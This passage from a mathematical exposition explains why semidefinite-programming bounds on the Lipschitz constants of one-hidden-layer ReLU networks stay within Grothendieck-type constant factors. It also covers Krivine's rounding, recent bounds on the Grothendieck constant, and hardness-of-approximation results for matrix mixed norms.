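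Pauli and colleagues also used the corrected program to train networks. LipSDP's condition is linear in ρ and the multipliers when the weights are fixed, and an equivalent form is linear in ρ and the weights when the multipliers are fixed. They therefore chose the multipliers in advance, for instance by solving LipSDP for an ordinary network trained on the same data, and enforced the condition while training the weights. Any nonnegative multipliers that satisfy the condition prove a bound, so a poor choice makes training more restrictive than necessary but never makes the bound false. Ul Abdeen and colleagues avoid fixing the multipliers by rewriting the network in new variables, in which the condition is convex in the weights and multipliers together.

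## Why Grothendieck's inequalities keep the relaxation within a constant factor

Replacing signs with unit vectors can raise the maximum. The proofs below bound this increase by converting the optimal unit vectors back into signs, a step called **rounding**. The value of these signs is at most the exact maximum. If it is also at least α times the relaxed value, then the relaxed value is at most 1/α times the exact maximum. The proofs round with a random hyperplane, as Goemans and Williamson did for MAXCUT.

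### Cutting the vectors with a random hyperplane

The coordinates of the random vector h are independent standard normal variables, so h is equally likely to point in any direction. Each unit vector vᵢ gets the sign zᵢ = +1 if h·vᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Vectors on the same side of the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to h therefore get the same sign.

Now consider two of the vectors, at an angle θ to each other. Whether they receive different signs depends only on the part of h that lies in their common plane, and this part also points in a uniformly random direction. The line perpendicular to it passes between the two vectors with probability θ/π. In that case the product zᵢzⱼ is −1, and otherwise it is 1, so its average is 1 − 2θ/π. Since θ = arccos(vᵢ·vⱼ) and arccos t = π/2 − arcsin t,

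average of zᵢzⱼ = (2/π) arcsin(vᵢ·vⱼ).

On average, a cut preserves inner products of 1 and −1 but shrinks those near zero to about 2/π (64 percent) of their size. For unit vectors at 120 degrees, the inner product of −1/2 becomes −1/3 on average.

### The ratio for Euclidean perturbations

Let F be the Euclidean formal constant and S the bound from the semidefinite program. Then S² is the sum of CᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, where C = ¼BᵀB and Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ for the optimal unit vectors. A random cut produces signs whose average value is

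(2/π) Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ arcsin(Xᵢⱼ).

This sum can be compared with S² by treating the matrices as a whole, because C and X are both positive semidefinite. A term-by-term comparison fails because arcsin t is larger than t for positive t and smaller for negative t, and the entries of C can have either sign.

The proof needs a fact about entrywise products that goes back to Issai Schur. Suppose that Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ and Yᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ. For each i, let vᵢ⊗wᵢ be the tensor product, the list of all products of a coordinate of vᵢ with a coordinate of wᵢ. The inner product of two such lists is

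(vᵢ⊗wᵢ)·(vⱼ⊗wⱼ) = (vᵢ·vⱼ)(wᵢ·wⱼ) = XᵢⱼYᵢⱼ.

The entrywise product of X and Y therefore consists of inner products of vectors, so it is positive semidefinite. Applying this repeatedly to X shows that the matrices with entries Xᵢⱼ³, Xᵢⱼ⁵ and so on are also positive semidefinite.

The power series of the arcsine is

arcsin t = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …

It converges for all t from −1 to 1, and all its coefficients are positive. The matrix with entries arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) − Xᵢⱼ is thus a sum of positive semidefinite matrices with positive weights, so it is positive semidefinite as well. Multiplying it entry by entry with C and adding up gives a number that is at least zero, by the same rule that produced the dual program. Hence

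Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) ≥ Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼXᵢⱼ = S².

The average value of the rounded signs is at least (2/π)S², so at least one cut reaches that much. No choice of signs can exceed F². It follows that (2/π)S² ≤ F², or

F ≤ S ≤ √(π/2) F ≈ 1.253 F.

The inequality for the squares, with its factor of π/2, is the **little Grothendieck inequality**. In *Separating the NP-Hardness of the Grothendieck problem from the Little-Grothendieck problem*, Bhattiprolu, Lee and Tulsiani credit the constant to Rietz (1974) and also point to Yurii Nesterov's 1998 analysis of the semidefinite program, but Heilman, Jones and Malavolta credit Grothendieck himself in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026). *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, says that π/2 is the exact worst case, so no better analysis of the same program could lower it. Wang and colleagues applied the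 inequality to networks and proved a ratio of √(π/2) for the Euclidean formal constant of any network with one hidden layer.

The ratio also holds for LipSDP-Neuron, which has the same optimal value. LipSDP-Layer has no finite ratio, because rescaling a single neuron can make its bound arbitrarily loose.

### Rounding the running example

In the running example, the optimal v₁, v₂ and v₃ lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Any line through the origin that misses all three separates one from the other two, so rounding always produces two equal signs and one opposite sign. The sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ is then ±1, and the identity from the dual certificate, ¼‖At‖² = 9/8 − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)²/8, gives 9/8 − 1/8 = 1, which is the exact value. The general theorem guarantees only that ¼‖At‖² is at least (2/π)(9/8) ≈ 0.716 on average.

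The relaxation itself is also closer than the π/2 bound guarantees, with a ratio of 9/8 for the squares. The matrix AᵀA in this example has rows that sum to zero and no positive off-diagonal entries, so it is a weighted Laplacian, the kind of matrix that arises from MAXCUT. For such a matrix, the value of a sign vector is a sum of nonnegative multiples of 1 − zᵢzⱼ. A term-by-term comparison now works, because the average of 1 − zᵢzⱼ after a cut is at least 0.878 times 1 − vᵢ·vⱼ. Friedland and Lim, in *Symmetric Grothendieck Inequality*, present the two results as one inequality applied to different families of matrices, with the constant π/2 for positive semidefinite matrices and 1/0.878, about 1.138, for weighted Laplacians.

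A network belongs to the Laplacian family when the vectors uᵢwᵢ sum to zero and no two of them form an acute angle. For such a network, the Euclidean bound is at most √1.138 ≈ 1.067 times the formal constant. The ratio in the running example is 1.061, close to this limit.

### Grothendieck's inequality for max-norm perturbations

The max-norm program pairs vectors gⱼ for the input coordinates with vectors vᵢ for the neurons. **Grothendieck's inequality** covers every sum of this form. It states that there is a finite number K such that, for every real matrix M and all unit vectors gⱼ and vᵢ,

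Σⱼᵢ Mⱼᵢ (gⱼ·vᵢ) ≤ K × the maximum of Σⱼᵢ Mⱼᵢ pⱼzᵢ over all signs pⱼ and zᵢ.

The smallest such K is the Grothendieck constant K_G. For matrices of a fixed size, a finite K trivially exists, but Friedland and Lim stress that the inequality holds with one K for matrices of all sizes. If M = ½B, the maximum of the left-hand side is the value of the max-norm program, and the maximum on the right is the formal constant. The program therefore has approximation ratio K_G for every network with one hidden layer, regardless of the number of inputs and neurons. This is the second ratio theorem of Wang and colleagues, and it also applies to the 2018 program of Raghunathan and colleagues, which has the same optimal value.

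The little inequality is the special case in which M is positive semidefinite. Bhattiprolu and colleagues explain that, for such a matrix, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that pᵀMz is at most the larger of pᵀMp and zᵀMz, so two separate sign vectors achieve no more than one sign vector used twice.

### Why the positive semidefinite argument fails

The symmetric matrix C in the max-norm program has a zero diagonal, so unless B is zero, C has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The matrix with entries arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) − Xᵢⱼ is still positive semidefinite, but the entries of its entrywise product with C can now sum to a negative number, so a cut can lose more than a fraction 1 − 2/π of the relaxation's value.

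The loss can be large when an objective rewards many small inner products and penalizes inner products of 1, because a cut shrinks the small ones and preserves those equal to 1. In one example, a very large number N of unit vectors x₁, …, x_N are spread evenly over a sphere in a high dimension and serve as both gⱼ and vᵢ. The entry Mⱼᵢ is a positive multiple of xⱼ·xᵢ, with 1/(2N) subtracted when j = i. The multiple is chosen so that the rewards add up to 1. The penalties add up to ½, so the relaxed value at these vectors is ½. No other unit vectors do better, because every eigenvalue of M is at most 1/(2N) in absolute value. After a cut, the rewards average about 2/π and the penalties are still ½, which leaves about 0.137, or 27 percent of the relaxed value.

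Matrices of this type, a positive semidefinite matrix minus a multiple of the identity, go back to Davie and Reeds, who used them to prove lower bounds on K_G. Other choices of signs may give a much better value on the same matrix, so the example shows a weakness of plain hyperplane rounding but doesn't establish a gap of this size in the relaxation.

For general quadratic forms, where any two signs can appear in a product, no constant factor bounds the gap. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, the gap grows in proportion to ln n for n signs. The max-norm program avoids this growth because every product in it pairs an input coordinate with a neuron.

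### A first proof of Grothendieck's inequality

Plain hyperplane rounding still proves the inequality, but with a poor constant. Let S be the largest relaxed value for M, attained by unit vectors gⱼ and vᵢ, and write tⱼᵢ = gⱼ·vᵢ. For any odd k, tⱼᵢᵏ is the inner product of the k-fold tensor powers of gⱼ and vᵢ, which are also unit vectors. They are therefore candidates for the relaxed maximum, so the sum of Mⱼᵢtⱼᵢᵏ is at most S. Replacing every gⱼ with its negative flips the sign of the sum, so the sum is also at least −S.

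The average value after a cut is (2/π) Σ Mⱼᵢ arcsin(tⱼᵢ). In the power series, the linear term contributes (2/π)S. The coefficients of the arcsine add up to arcsin 1 = π/2, so those of the higher powers add up to π/2 − 1, and these powers can take away at most (2/π)(π/2 − 1)S. What remains is at least

(2/π)(2 − π/2)S = (4/π − 1)S ≈ 0.273 S,

which proves K_G ≤ 1/0.273 ≈ 3.66. The high-dimensional example above loses exactly this much in the limit, so the analysis is as good as plain rounding allows. Heilman and colleagues use the same tensor-power argument for much more general ways of assigning signs.

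### Krivine's transformation

In 1977 Jean-Louis Krivine removed the uneven shrinkage by changing the vectors before the cut. Suppose that there are new unit vectors g′ⱼ and v′ᵢ with

g′ⱼ·v′ᵢ = sin(γ gⱼ·vᵢ)

for some number γ between 0 and π/2. After a random cut of the new vectors, the average of pⱼzᵢ is (2/π) arcsin(sin(γ gⱼ·vᵢ)), which equals (2γ/π)(gⱼ·vᵢ). Every inner product, large or small, shrinks by the same factor, and so does the whole objective, whatever the matrix M is.

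To build the new vectors, start from the series

sin(γt) = γt − γ³t³/6 + γ⁵t⁵/120 − …

The vector g′ⱼ is formed by concatenating the blocks √(γᵏ/k!) gⱼ⊗ᵏ for all odd k, where gⱼ⊗ᵏ is the k-fold tensor product of gⱼ with itself. The vector v′ᵢ is built from vᵢ in the same way, but with a minus sign on the blocks for k = 3, 7, 11 and so on. The inner product g′ⱼ·v′ᵢ is the sum of the inner products of matching blocks, each of which equals one term of the series, with the correct sign.

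The new vectors must also have length 1. The minus signs vanish on squaring, so both kinds of vector have squared length

γ + γ³/6 + γ⁵/120 + … = sinh γ.

Setting sinh γ = 1 means e^γ − e^(−γ) = 2. The positive solution is e^γ = 1 + √2, so γ = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. The average value of the rounded signs is then exactly (2γ/π)S, and no choice of signs exceeds the exact maximum. Therefore

K_G ≤ π/(2γ) = π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.782.

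This is **Krivine's bound**, and it is where the figure of 1.783 for max-norm perturbations comes from.

The method needs two separate families of vectors because the sine series has negative coefficients, which a single transformed family cannot produce in general. In the Euclidean program, the neurons' vectors are paired with one another, so a single family would have to supply both sides of every inner product. In the max-norm program, the transformation distorts the inner products within each family, but the objective does not include them.

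The construction uses infinite-dimensional vectors, but we need only their inner products to compute with them. The inner product is sin(γ gⱼ·vᵢ) between a coordinate and a neuron, sinh(γ gⱼ·gₖ) between two coordinates, and sinh(γ vᵢ·vₖ) between two neurons. These numbers form a finite positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal, and factoring it gives finite-dimensional vectors to cut with a random hyperplane.

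In the running example, the max-norm bound is 1.5 and the formal constant is about 1.366. A plain cut isolates each of the three neurons with probability 1/3. The resulting gradient has 1-norm 1 if the cut isolates neuron 1 and 1.366 if it isolates neuron 2 or 3, for an average of 1.244. Rounding Krivine's transformed vectors gives an average of 0.561 × 1.5 ≈ 0.842, as it does for every matrix with a relaxed value of 1.5. The transformation raises the guarantee for the worst matrices but can lower the result on easy ones, so it makes sense to round both ways and keep the better sign pattern.

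### What is known about the constant

Nobody knows the exact value of K_G, but the range of possible values narrowed sharply in 2026.

| Date | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s (Grothendieck) | π/2 ≈ 1.571 | sinh(π/2) ≈ 2.301 |
| 1977 (Krivine) | | 1.78221 |
| 1984 and 1991 (Davie; Reeds) | 1.6769 | |
| August 2026 | 6π/11 ≈ 1.7135 | 1.78187 |
| September 2026 | | 1.7813 |
| October 2026 | 1.773 | 1.77987 |

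Krivine conjectured that his bound was the exact value. In 2011 Mark Braverman, Konstantin Makarychev, Yury Makarychev and Assaf Naor mixed hyperplane cuts with cuts of another shape to prove that K_G is strictly smaller, but they did not state by how much. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) sharpened the estimates in their proof and obtained an improvement of only 10⁻¹⁷.

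Their idea led to a larger family of rounding methods, which project each vector onto several random directions instead of one and use an odd function of the resulting numbers to choose the sign. The average product of two signs is then (2/π)H(t), where the function H replaces the arcsine. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, state Krivine's method in this general form. If the inverse of H has the power series a₁t + a₃t³ + …, and γ is such that |a₁|γ + |a₃|γ³ + … is at most 1, then K_G ≤ π/(2γ). For a hyperplane, the inverse is the sine and the condition becomes sinh γ ≤ 1, but some other odd functions allow a larger γ and so give a smaller bound.

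*An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant* (2026), for example, projects the vectors onto a random plane and uses a degree-five polynomial to set the boundary between the signs. Saha and colleagues credit it and a parallel work with the first explicit improvements on Krivine's bound, of the order of 10⁻⁵, and then improved the bound by 3.47 × 10⁻⁴ themselves. The September entry in the table comes from *A computer-assisted upper bound of 1.7813 for the real Grothendieck constant* (Peng, 2026). The October upper bound comes from *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026), which uses five projections and raises the counterpart of γ from Krivine's 0.8814 to 0.8825.

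Lower bounds on K_G come from matrices for which the relaxation overshoots, or from limits on the rounding methods. Naor and Regev had proved that mixtures of the generalized methods come arbitrarily close to K_G. Saha and colleagues showed that none of these methods can have γ above 11/12, which gives K_G ≥ 6π/11. Heilman and colleagues then searched for hard matrices and good rounding methods together, because each helps find the other, and proved 1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799. Their search suggests a value near 1.779, but this is unproven.

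The October bounds rest on large numerical calculations with interval arithmetic, and AI tools helped to find and certify the results of Heilman and colleagues. Krivine's proof fits on a page. For a Lipschitz certificate the choice hardly matters, since the October bound raises the guaranteed share of the radius only from 56.1 to 56.2 percent. The new lower bound matters more, because it rules out any proof that the relaxation stays within a factor below 1.773 for all matrices. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no other efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than K_G. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a claimed proof of this conjecture, but according to the collection, its manuscripts are at different stages of verification.

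The bound on the ratio is tighter when the optimal vectors lie in few dimensions. MathWorld's *Grothendieck's Constant* gives the constant as exactly √2 for vectors in a plane, at most 1.4546 in three dimensions and at most π/2 in four. The optimal vectors for the running example lie in a plane, so √2 applies, and the actual max-norm ratio is about 1.098. The optimal vectors of larger programs may not lie in so few dimensions. Friedland and Lim show that d dimensions are enough once d(d + 1)/2 exceeds the number of vectors. For the image network with 1,041 vectors, this allows up to 46 dimensions, far more than these smaller constants cover.

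### From the proof to an activation pattern

The ratio theorems hold before anyone solves a program, but rounding also provides a check on the individual network. Factor the matrix X that the solver returns into unit vectors, cut them with a random hyperplane, and read off the neurons' signs. If the extra sign t₀ is −1, flip all the signs, which changes no norm. Then switch on the neurons whose sign is +1 and compute the norm of the resulting gradient directly. Since the formal constant is the largest such norm, the result L is a lower bound on it, and

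L ≤ formal constant ≤ semidefinite bound.

For max-norm perturbations, this calculation needs only the neurons' signs. The 1-norm already includes the best choice of signs for the input coordinates, so L is at least the value of the rounded pairs.

Both ends of this range can be proved without trusting the solver. A dual certificate proves the upper bound, and any activation pattern proves a lower bound, so an inaccurate X can at worst lead to a poor pattern. Switching single neurons on or off whenever this increases the norm can improve the pattern further.

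Each cut takes little time compared with solving the program, so one can try many of them. In the Euclidean case, the average squared norm over the cuts is at least 2/π of the largest possible one. At least 1.7 percent of cuts must therefore reach 99 percent of the average, because otherwise the average would be lower. The chance that none of 400 independent cuts does so is below one in a thousand.

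For a particular network, the ratio of the semidefinite bound to the lower bound L is often more informative than the worst-case ratio. If the semidefinite bound is 1.05 times L, it exceeds the formal constant by at most 5 percent, so a better algorithm for bounding that constant could enlarge the certified radius by at most 5 percent.

Rounding tests the semidefinite bound only against the formal Lipschitz constant, since it may return an activation pattern that no input produces. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), all entries of B are positive, so the optimal unit vectors coincide and every cut gives the pattern with both neurons on. The slope for that pattern is 2, which equals the semidefinite bound, so the formal constant is exactly 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

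## Why the constants cannot be improved, and how they depend on the norm

On some networks, the semidefinite bounds are almost as loose as the ratio theorems allow. For Euclidean perturbations, no other efficient method can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. For max-norm perturbations, the same holds if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Both limits come from theorems about mixed norms of matrices, which extend to Lipschitz constants through a network built from absolute values. For input norms with p strictly between 1 and 2, no efficient method can guarantee even a constant ratio unless P = NP, while at p = 1 the formal Lipschitz constant is easy to compute exactly.

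### Exact computation

Scaman and Virmaux start from the NP-hard problem of maximizing σᵀHσ over vectors σ in [0,1]ⁿ, where H is a positive definite matrix. They factor H as WWᵀ and build a network with n inputs and n hidden neurons, whose weight vectors wᵢ are the rows of W and whose output weights are all 1. If the neurons have slopes σ, the gradient is Wᵀσ and its squared length is σᵀHσ. The maximum is at a corner of the cube, where every slope is 0 or 1, so it equals the square of the formal constant. Since H has full rank, the weight vectors are linearly independent, so the numbers wᵢ·x can take any combination of signs. Every activation pattern therefore occurs, so the true and formal constants are equal, and computing either is NP-hard.

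For max-norm perturbations, the hardness comes from MAXCUT by way of the **cut norm** of a matrix. The cut norm is the largest absolute value of the sum of the entries where any subset of the rows crosses any subset of the columns. Alon and Naor proved in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck’s Inequality* that computing it is MAXSNP-hard, which implies that even approximating it within some constant factor above 1 is NP-hard.

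Wang and colleagues turn the cut norm into a formal Lipschitz constant. Their network has one neuron for each column of the matrix. The neuron's weight vector is the column with one more coordinate appended, the sum of the column, and its output weight is 1. Switching on a set of neurons adds up the chosen columns, which gives one number for each row. Let P be the total of the positive numbers and N the total size of the negative ones. The best choice of rows takes either all the positive numbers or all the negative ones and achieves max(P, N). The gradient contains all these numbers and, in the extra coordinate, their sum, so its 1-norm is

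P + N + |P − N| = 2 max(P, N).

The formal constant is therefore exactly twice the cut norm as Alon and Naor define it, with an absolute value around the sum. Wang and colleagues omit the absolute value, and the identity can then fail. For the one-entry matrix −1, the largest sum is 0, attained by choosing no entries, but the network's formal constant is 2.

When the matrix comes from a graph, the network is simple. Give every edge a direction. The network has one input coordinate per edge and one neuron per vertex. The neuron's weight is 1 on edges that leave its vertex, −1 on edges that enter it and 0 on all others. Now switch on some of the vertices. An edge between two vertices that are on contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the gradient, an edge between two that are off contributes 0, and an edge between one of each contributes 1 or −1. The 1-norm of the gradient is the number of edges that run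 between the two groups, so the formal constant is the size of the maximum cut. For a triangle it is 2. (Alon and Naor's matrix contains every edge twice, with opposite signs, but one copy is enough here.)

The true constant is the same because some input produces the activation pattern of a maximum cut. The only restriction on the neurons' inputs is that they sum to zero over each connected component of the graph, and a maximum cut has vertices on both sides of every component that contains an edge.

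Johan Håstad proved that approximating MAXCUT within a factor below 17/16 is NP-hard, and this limit applies to both max-norm constants. Alon and Naor note that a similar construction from directed cuts raises the limit to 13/12, or about 1.083, which is still far below the ratio of 1.783.

### Tight limits for the mixed norms

The infinity-to-2 norm of a matrix M is the largest Euclidean length of Ms over sign vectors s. It equals the largest 1-norm of Mᵀa over vectors a of Euclidean length 1, because both are the maximum of aᵀMs over the same a and s. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014) use the second form in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* to prove that approximating the norm within any factor below √(π/2) is NP-hard. Khot and Naor had obtained the same limit earlier, but only under the Unique Games Conjecture.

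The constant comes from the average of |a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ| over all sign vectors x, where a is a vector of length 1. Up to scaling, this average is the 1-norm of a linear function of a. If a has a single nonzero coordinate, the average is 1. If all coordinates of a are small, the sum behaves like a standard normal variable, and the average is close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The ratio between the two cases is √(π/2).

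The proof combines many copies of this calculation with the label cover problem, in which every vertex of a graph receives a label from a fixed list and every edge allows only some pairs of labels at its ends. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which some labelling satisfies every edge from those in which no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the edges. Briët and colleagues give each vertex a vector with one coordinate per label, and impose linear equations on the vectors at the two ends of each edge. The objective averages the quantity above over the vertices.

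A labelling that satisfies every edge gives each vertex a vector whose only nonzero coordinate is at its label. These vectors satisfy all the equations and give an objective of 1. In the other kind of instance, an objective clearly above 0.798 would require many vectors with a large coordinate, and reading labels off these coordinates would satisfy more edges than is possible. An algorithm with a ratio below √(π/2) could therefore tell the two kinds apart.

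For the infinity-to-1 norm, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved in 2009 that, under the Unique Games Conjecture, approximation within any factor below K_G is NP-hard. Bhattiprolu and colleagues point out that Raghavendra and Steurer did this without knowing the value of K_G. Their method takes any solution of the semidefinite program whose value exceeds that of the best signs by some factor and turns it into a hardness proof for that factor. Given the October 2026 lower bound on K_G, approximation within any factor below 1.773 is therefore NP-hard under the conjecture.

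Less is known without the conjecture. For the special case of positive semidefinite matrices, Briët and colleagues' result implies that approximating the infinity-to-1 norm within any factor below π/2 ≈ 1.571 is NP-hard. A factor of π/2 is achievable for these matrices, so a higher limit has to come from matrices that are not positive semidefinite. Bhattiprolu and colleagues proved a higher limit in 2022. They take Briët and colleagues' matrix, scaled so that the value is 1 in the satisfiable case and at most about 2/π in the other, and subtract a small multiple λ of the identity, as Davie and Reeds had done for lower bounds on K_G.

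The value is now a sum over two sign vectors, and the subtracted part lowers it by λ if they are equal. The two cases then give 1 − λ and 2/π − λ, and subtracting the same amount from both numbers raises their ratio above π/2. Two different sign vectors could lower the value by less than λ, so most of the proof shows that an optimal pair agrees almost everywhere, up to an error that is small only if λ is tiny. With λ = 1/30,000, the proof gives a factor of at least π/2 + 3·10⁻⁶. The increase over π/2 is negligible in size, but it establishes that the general problem is harder to approximate than the positive semidefinite one, if P ≠ NP.

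### From matrices to networks

The formal constant is half the mixed norm of B = [A, Ae]. The last column of B is the sum of the others, so hardness results for general matrices don't automatically apply to it. Wang and colleagues cite the limits for mixed norms and only conjecture that their own bounds on the formal constant are hard to improve. A short derivation shows that the limits also hold for matrices of this form and for the true constant.

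Let M be any matrix, with columns m₁, …, mₙ, and consider

f(x) = |m₁·x| + … + |mₙ·x|.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), this is a network with one hidden layer, 2n neurons, output weights all equal to 1 and no biases. When every mⱼ·x is nonzero, the gradient is Ms, where s is the vector of signs of the mⱼ·x. The q-norm of the gradient, and therefore the true Lipschitz constant, is at most the infinity-to-q norm of M.

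For the other direction, let s be a sign vector for which ‖Ms‖_q is largest, whether or not any input produces it. Choose an x of p-norm 1 with (Ms)·x = ‖Ms‖_q, which exists because the p-norm and the q-norm are dual. Each |mⱼ·x| is at least sⱼ(mⱼ·x), so

f(x) ≥ (Ms)·x = ‖Ms‖_q.

Since f(0) = 0 and x is at distance 1 from the origin, the Lipschitz constant of f is at least ‖Ms‖_q. So the true Lipschitz constant equals the infinity-to-q norm of M for every input norm p.

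The formal constant has the same value. Each pair of neurons with weights mⱼ and −mⱼ contributes mⱼ, −mⱼ or 0 to the gradient, and by convexity some choice without zeros attains the maximum.

An efficient algorithm that approximates either constant within a factor c for every network with one hidden layer would thus approximate the mixed norm of every matrix within c. The limits for matrix norms therefore apply to these networks too, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below √(π/2) for Euclidean perturbations if P ≠ NP, or below K_G for max-norm perturbations under the Unique Games Conjecture. Both limits hold even for networks with positive output weights and no biases.

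The running example is equivalent to a network of this kind. Because ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2 and the example's three weight vectors sum to zero, the linear parts cancel and the network equals (|w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|)/2.

Replacing its three vectors with a very large number N of unit vectors, spread evenly over the sphere in d dimensions, gives a network for which the Euclidean program's bound is about as loose as it can be. The sum of the |mⱼ·x| is then almost the same for every unit vector x, so f is almost a multiple of the Euclidean length. For large d, its Lipschitz constant is close to N√(2/(πd)). In the semidefinite program, the best unit vectors for the neurons with weights mⱼ and −mⱼ are opposite, so each pair needs only one vector vⱼ. Choosing vⱼ = mⱼ gives the value N/√d, which is optimal because the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM is N/d. The ratio of the bound to the true constant is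 1.111 in the plane, 1.222 in ten dimensions and 1.250 in a hundred, and it approaches √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 as d grows.

Matrices on which Grothendieck's inequality is nearly tight give networks whose max-norm bound is nearly K_G times the true constant. Since K_G is at least 1.773, for some networks with one hidden layer the bound is more than 1.77 times the true constant.

### Input norms above 2

For other values of p, one can again replace the signs in Bz by unit vectors. Coordinate j of Bz then becomes a vector Gⱼ, and the relaxed value is

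½ (|G₁|^q + … + |G_d|^q)^(1/q).

The squared length of Gⱼ is linear in the matrix X, so |Gⱼ|^q is a linear function raised to the power q/2. If p is at least 2, then q is at most 2 and |Gⱼ|^q is concave in X. Maximizing a sum of concave functions over a convex set is a convex problem, which solvers handle well. If p is below 2, |Gⱼ|^q is convex in X, and the maximization problem can have many local optima.

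Grothendieck's inequality limits the loss in both cases. Because the p-norm and the q-norm are dual, there are weights cⱼ with p-norm 1 for which the relaxed value is ½ Σ cⱼ|Gⱼ|. Multiplying each row of B by its weight and applying the inequality to the new matrix gives signs z for which ½ Σ cⱼ|(Bz)ⱼ| is at least 1/K_G of the relaxed value. This sum is at most ½‖Bz‖_q, so the relaxed value is at most K_G times the formal constant. The threshold at p = 2 comes from the difficulty of computing the relaxed value.

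Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) collect the known approximation ratios in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*. They credit the bound K_G for all p ≥ 2 to Nesterov, and a better one for p near 2 to Daureen Steinberg. Write γᵣ for the r-th root of the average of |g|ʳ, where g is a standard normal variable. For the infinity-to-q norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, Steinberg's ratio is √(π/2) × γₚ. Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that approximating this norm within any factor below √(π/2)/γ_q is NP-hard. At p = 2 both γₚ and γ_q equal 1, so Steinberg's ratio equals the hardness limit. At p = 3 the ratio is about 1.465 and the hardness limit about 1.386. A later algorithm by the same group comes within a factor of about 1.13 of the hardness limit for every p ≥ 2. At p = ∞ its ratio is roughly Krivine's bound.

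### Input norms below 2

For p strictly between 1 and 2, approximating the infinity-to-q norm within any constant factor is NP-hard, a result that Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues credit to Aditya Bhaskara and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan (2011). Under the stronger assumption that some problems in NP have no algorithm that runs in time 2^((log n)^c) for any constant c, no efficient algorithm achieves the factor 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. This factor is called almost polynomial because it grows faster than every power of log n but more slowly than every power of n. These results carry over to the true and formal constants through the absolute-value network. On the positive side, Steinberg's general bound gives a ratio of order n^(25/128), where n is the larger dimension of the matrix.

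The limit concerns growth with network size, so a bound for a network of moderate size can still be useful. For p below 2, the p-norm of a perturbation is at least its Euclidean length, so any Euclidean Lipschitz bound is also valid for p. With d inputs, the semidefinite Euclidean bound is at most √(π/2) × d^(1/p − 1/2) times the formal constant for p. For p = 1.5 and images of 784 pixels, this factor is about 3.8.

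The difficulty disappears at p = 1, because the gradient norm is then the largest absolute value of any coordinate, and we can treat each coordinate separately. Coordinate j of the gradient is the sum of the entries in row j of A that belong to neurons that are on. It is largest when exactly the neurons with positive entries are on, and most negative when exactly those with negative entries are on. The formal constant is therefore the largest absolute value we get by summing the positive entries and the negative entries of each row separately. In the running example the rows are (1, −1/2, −1/2) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2), so the formal constant is 1.

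This calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights. Its result is the formal constant, which can still exceed the true one.

Wang and colleagues remark that estimating the formal constant can be much harder when p is below 2. The remark does not hold for p = 1, where the problem is easier than for any p ≥ 2.

| Input norm p | Gradient norm q | Guaranteed ratio to the formal constant | Limit for efficient algorithms |
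|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 1 (exact) | none |
| between 1 and 2 | between 2 and ∞ | grows with network size | no constant ratio if P ≠ NP |
| 2 | 2 | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 | the same, if P ≠ NP |
| 3 | 3/2 | 1.465 | 1.386, if P ≠ NP |
| ∞ | 1 | K_G, at most 1.780 | π/2 + 3·10⁻⁶ if P ≠ NP; K_G under the Unique Games Conjecture |

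## When the guarantee covers the true Lipschitz constant

The ratios √(π/2) and K_G for the semidefinite bound are relative to the formal Lipschitz constant, but the largest radius that a Lipschitz bound could certify depends on the true constant. For networks with one hidden layer, the two constants are equal if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent or if all output weights have the same sign. In other networks, the formal constant can exceed the true one by a factor proportional to the number of neurons.

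### Linearly independent weight vectors

The two constants are equal whenever the weight vectors are linearly independent, whatever the biases, input norm or mixture of output signs. In that case Wx takes every value in n-dimensional space, so for any choice of signs, some input gives the numbers wᵢ·x + bᵢ those signs, and every activation pattern occurs. The weight vectors in Scaman and Virmaux's hardness proof are linearly independent, so the result applies there.

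The neurons' weight vectors can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, and almost every weight matrix of that shape meets the condition. A network with 784 input pixels and 256 hidden neurons would normally meet it, so its semidefinite bounds would be within factors of √(π/2) and K_G of its true Lipschitz constants.

The true Lipschitz constant covers all real inputs, including some that resemble no image. For example, ReLU(x − 1000) has true constant 1 but is flat for every x between 0 and 1. A certificate based on the true constant is still valid here, but a bound restricted to realistic inputs could be far smaller.

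### Output weights of one sign

A same-sign network may have far more neurons than inputs, so many activation patterns may never occur. The guarantee still covers the network's true Lipschitz constant despite these missing patterns.

Suppose that all output weights are positive and all biases are zero, and write aᵢ = uᵢwᵢ for the columns of A. ReLU(t) is the larger of 0 and t, which is also the maximum of λt over all λ between 0 and 1. Adding up the neurons gives

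f(x) = the maximum of (λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ)·x over all λᵢ between 0 and 1.

The sums λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ form a polytope Z, the **zonotope** generated by the aᵢ. So f(x) is the maximum of z·x over z in Z, which means f is the support function of Z. By convexity, the formal constant is the largest q-norm of any point in Z.

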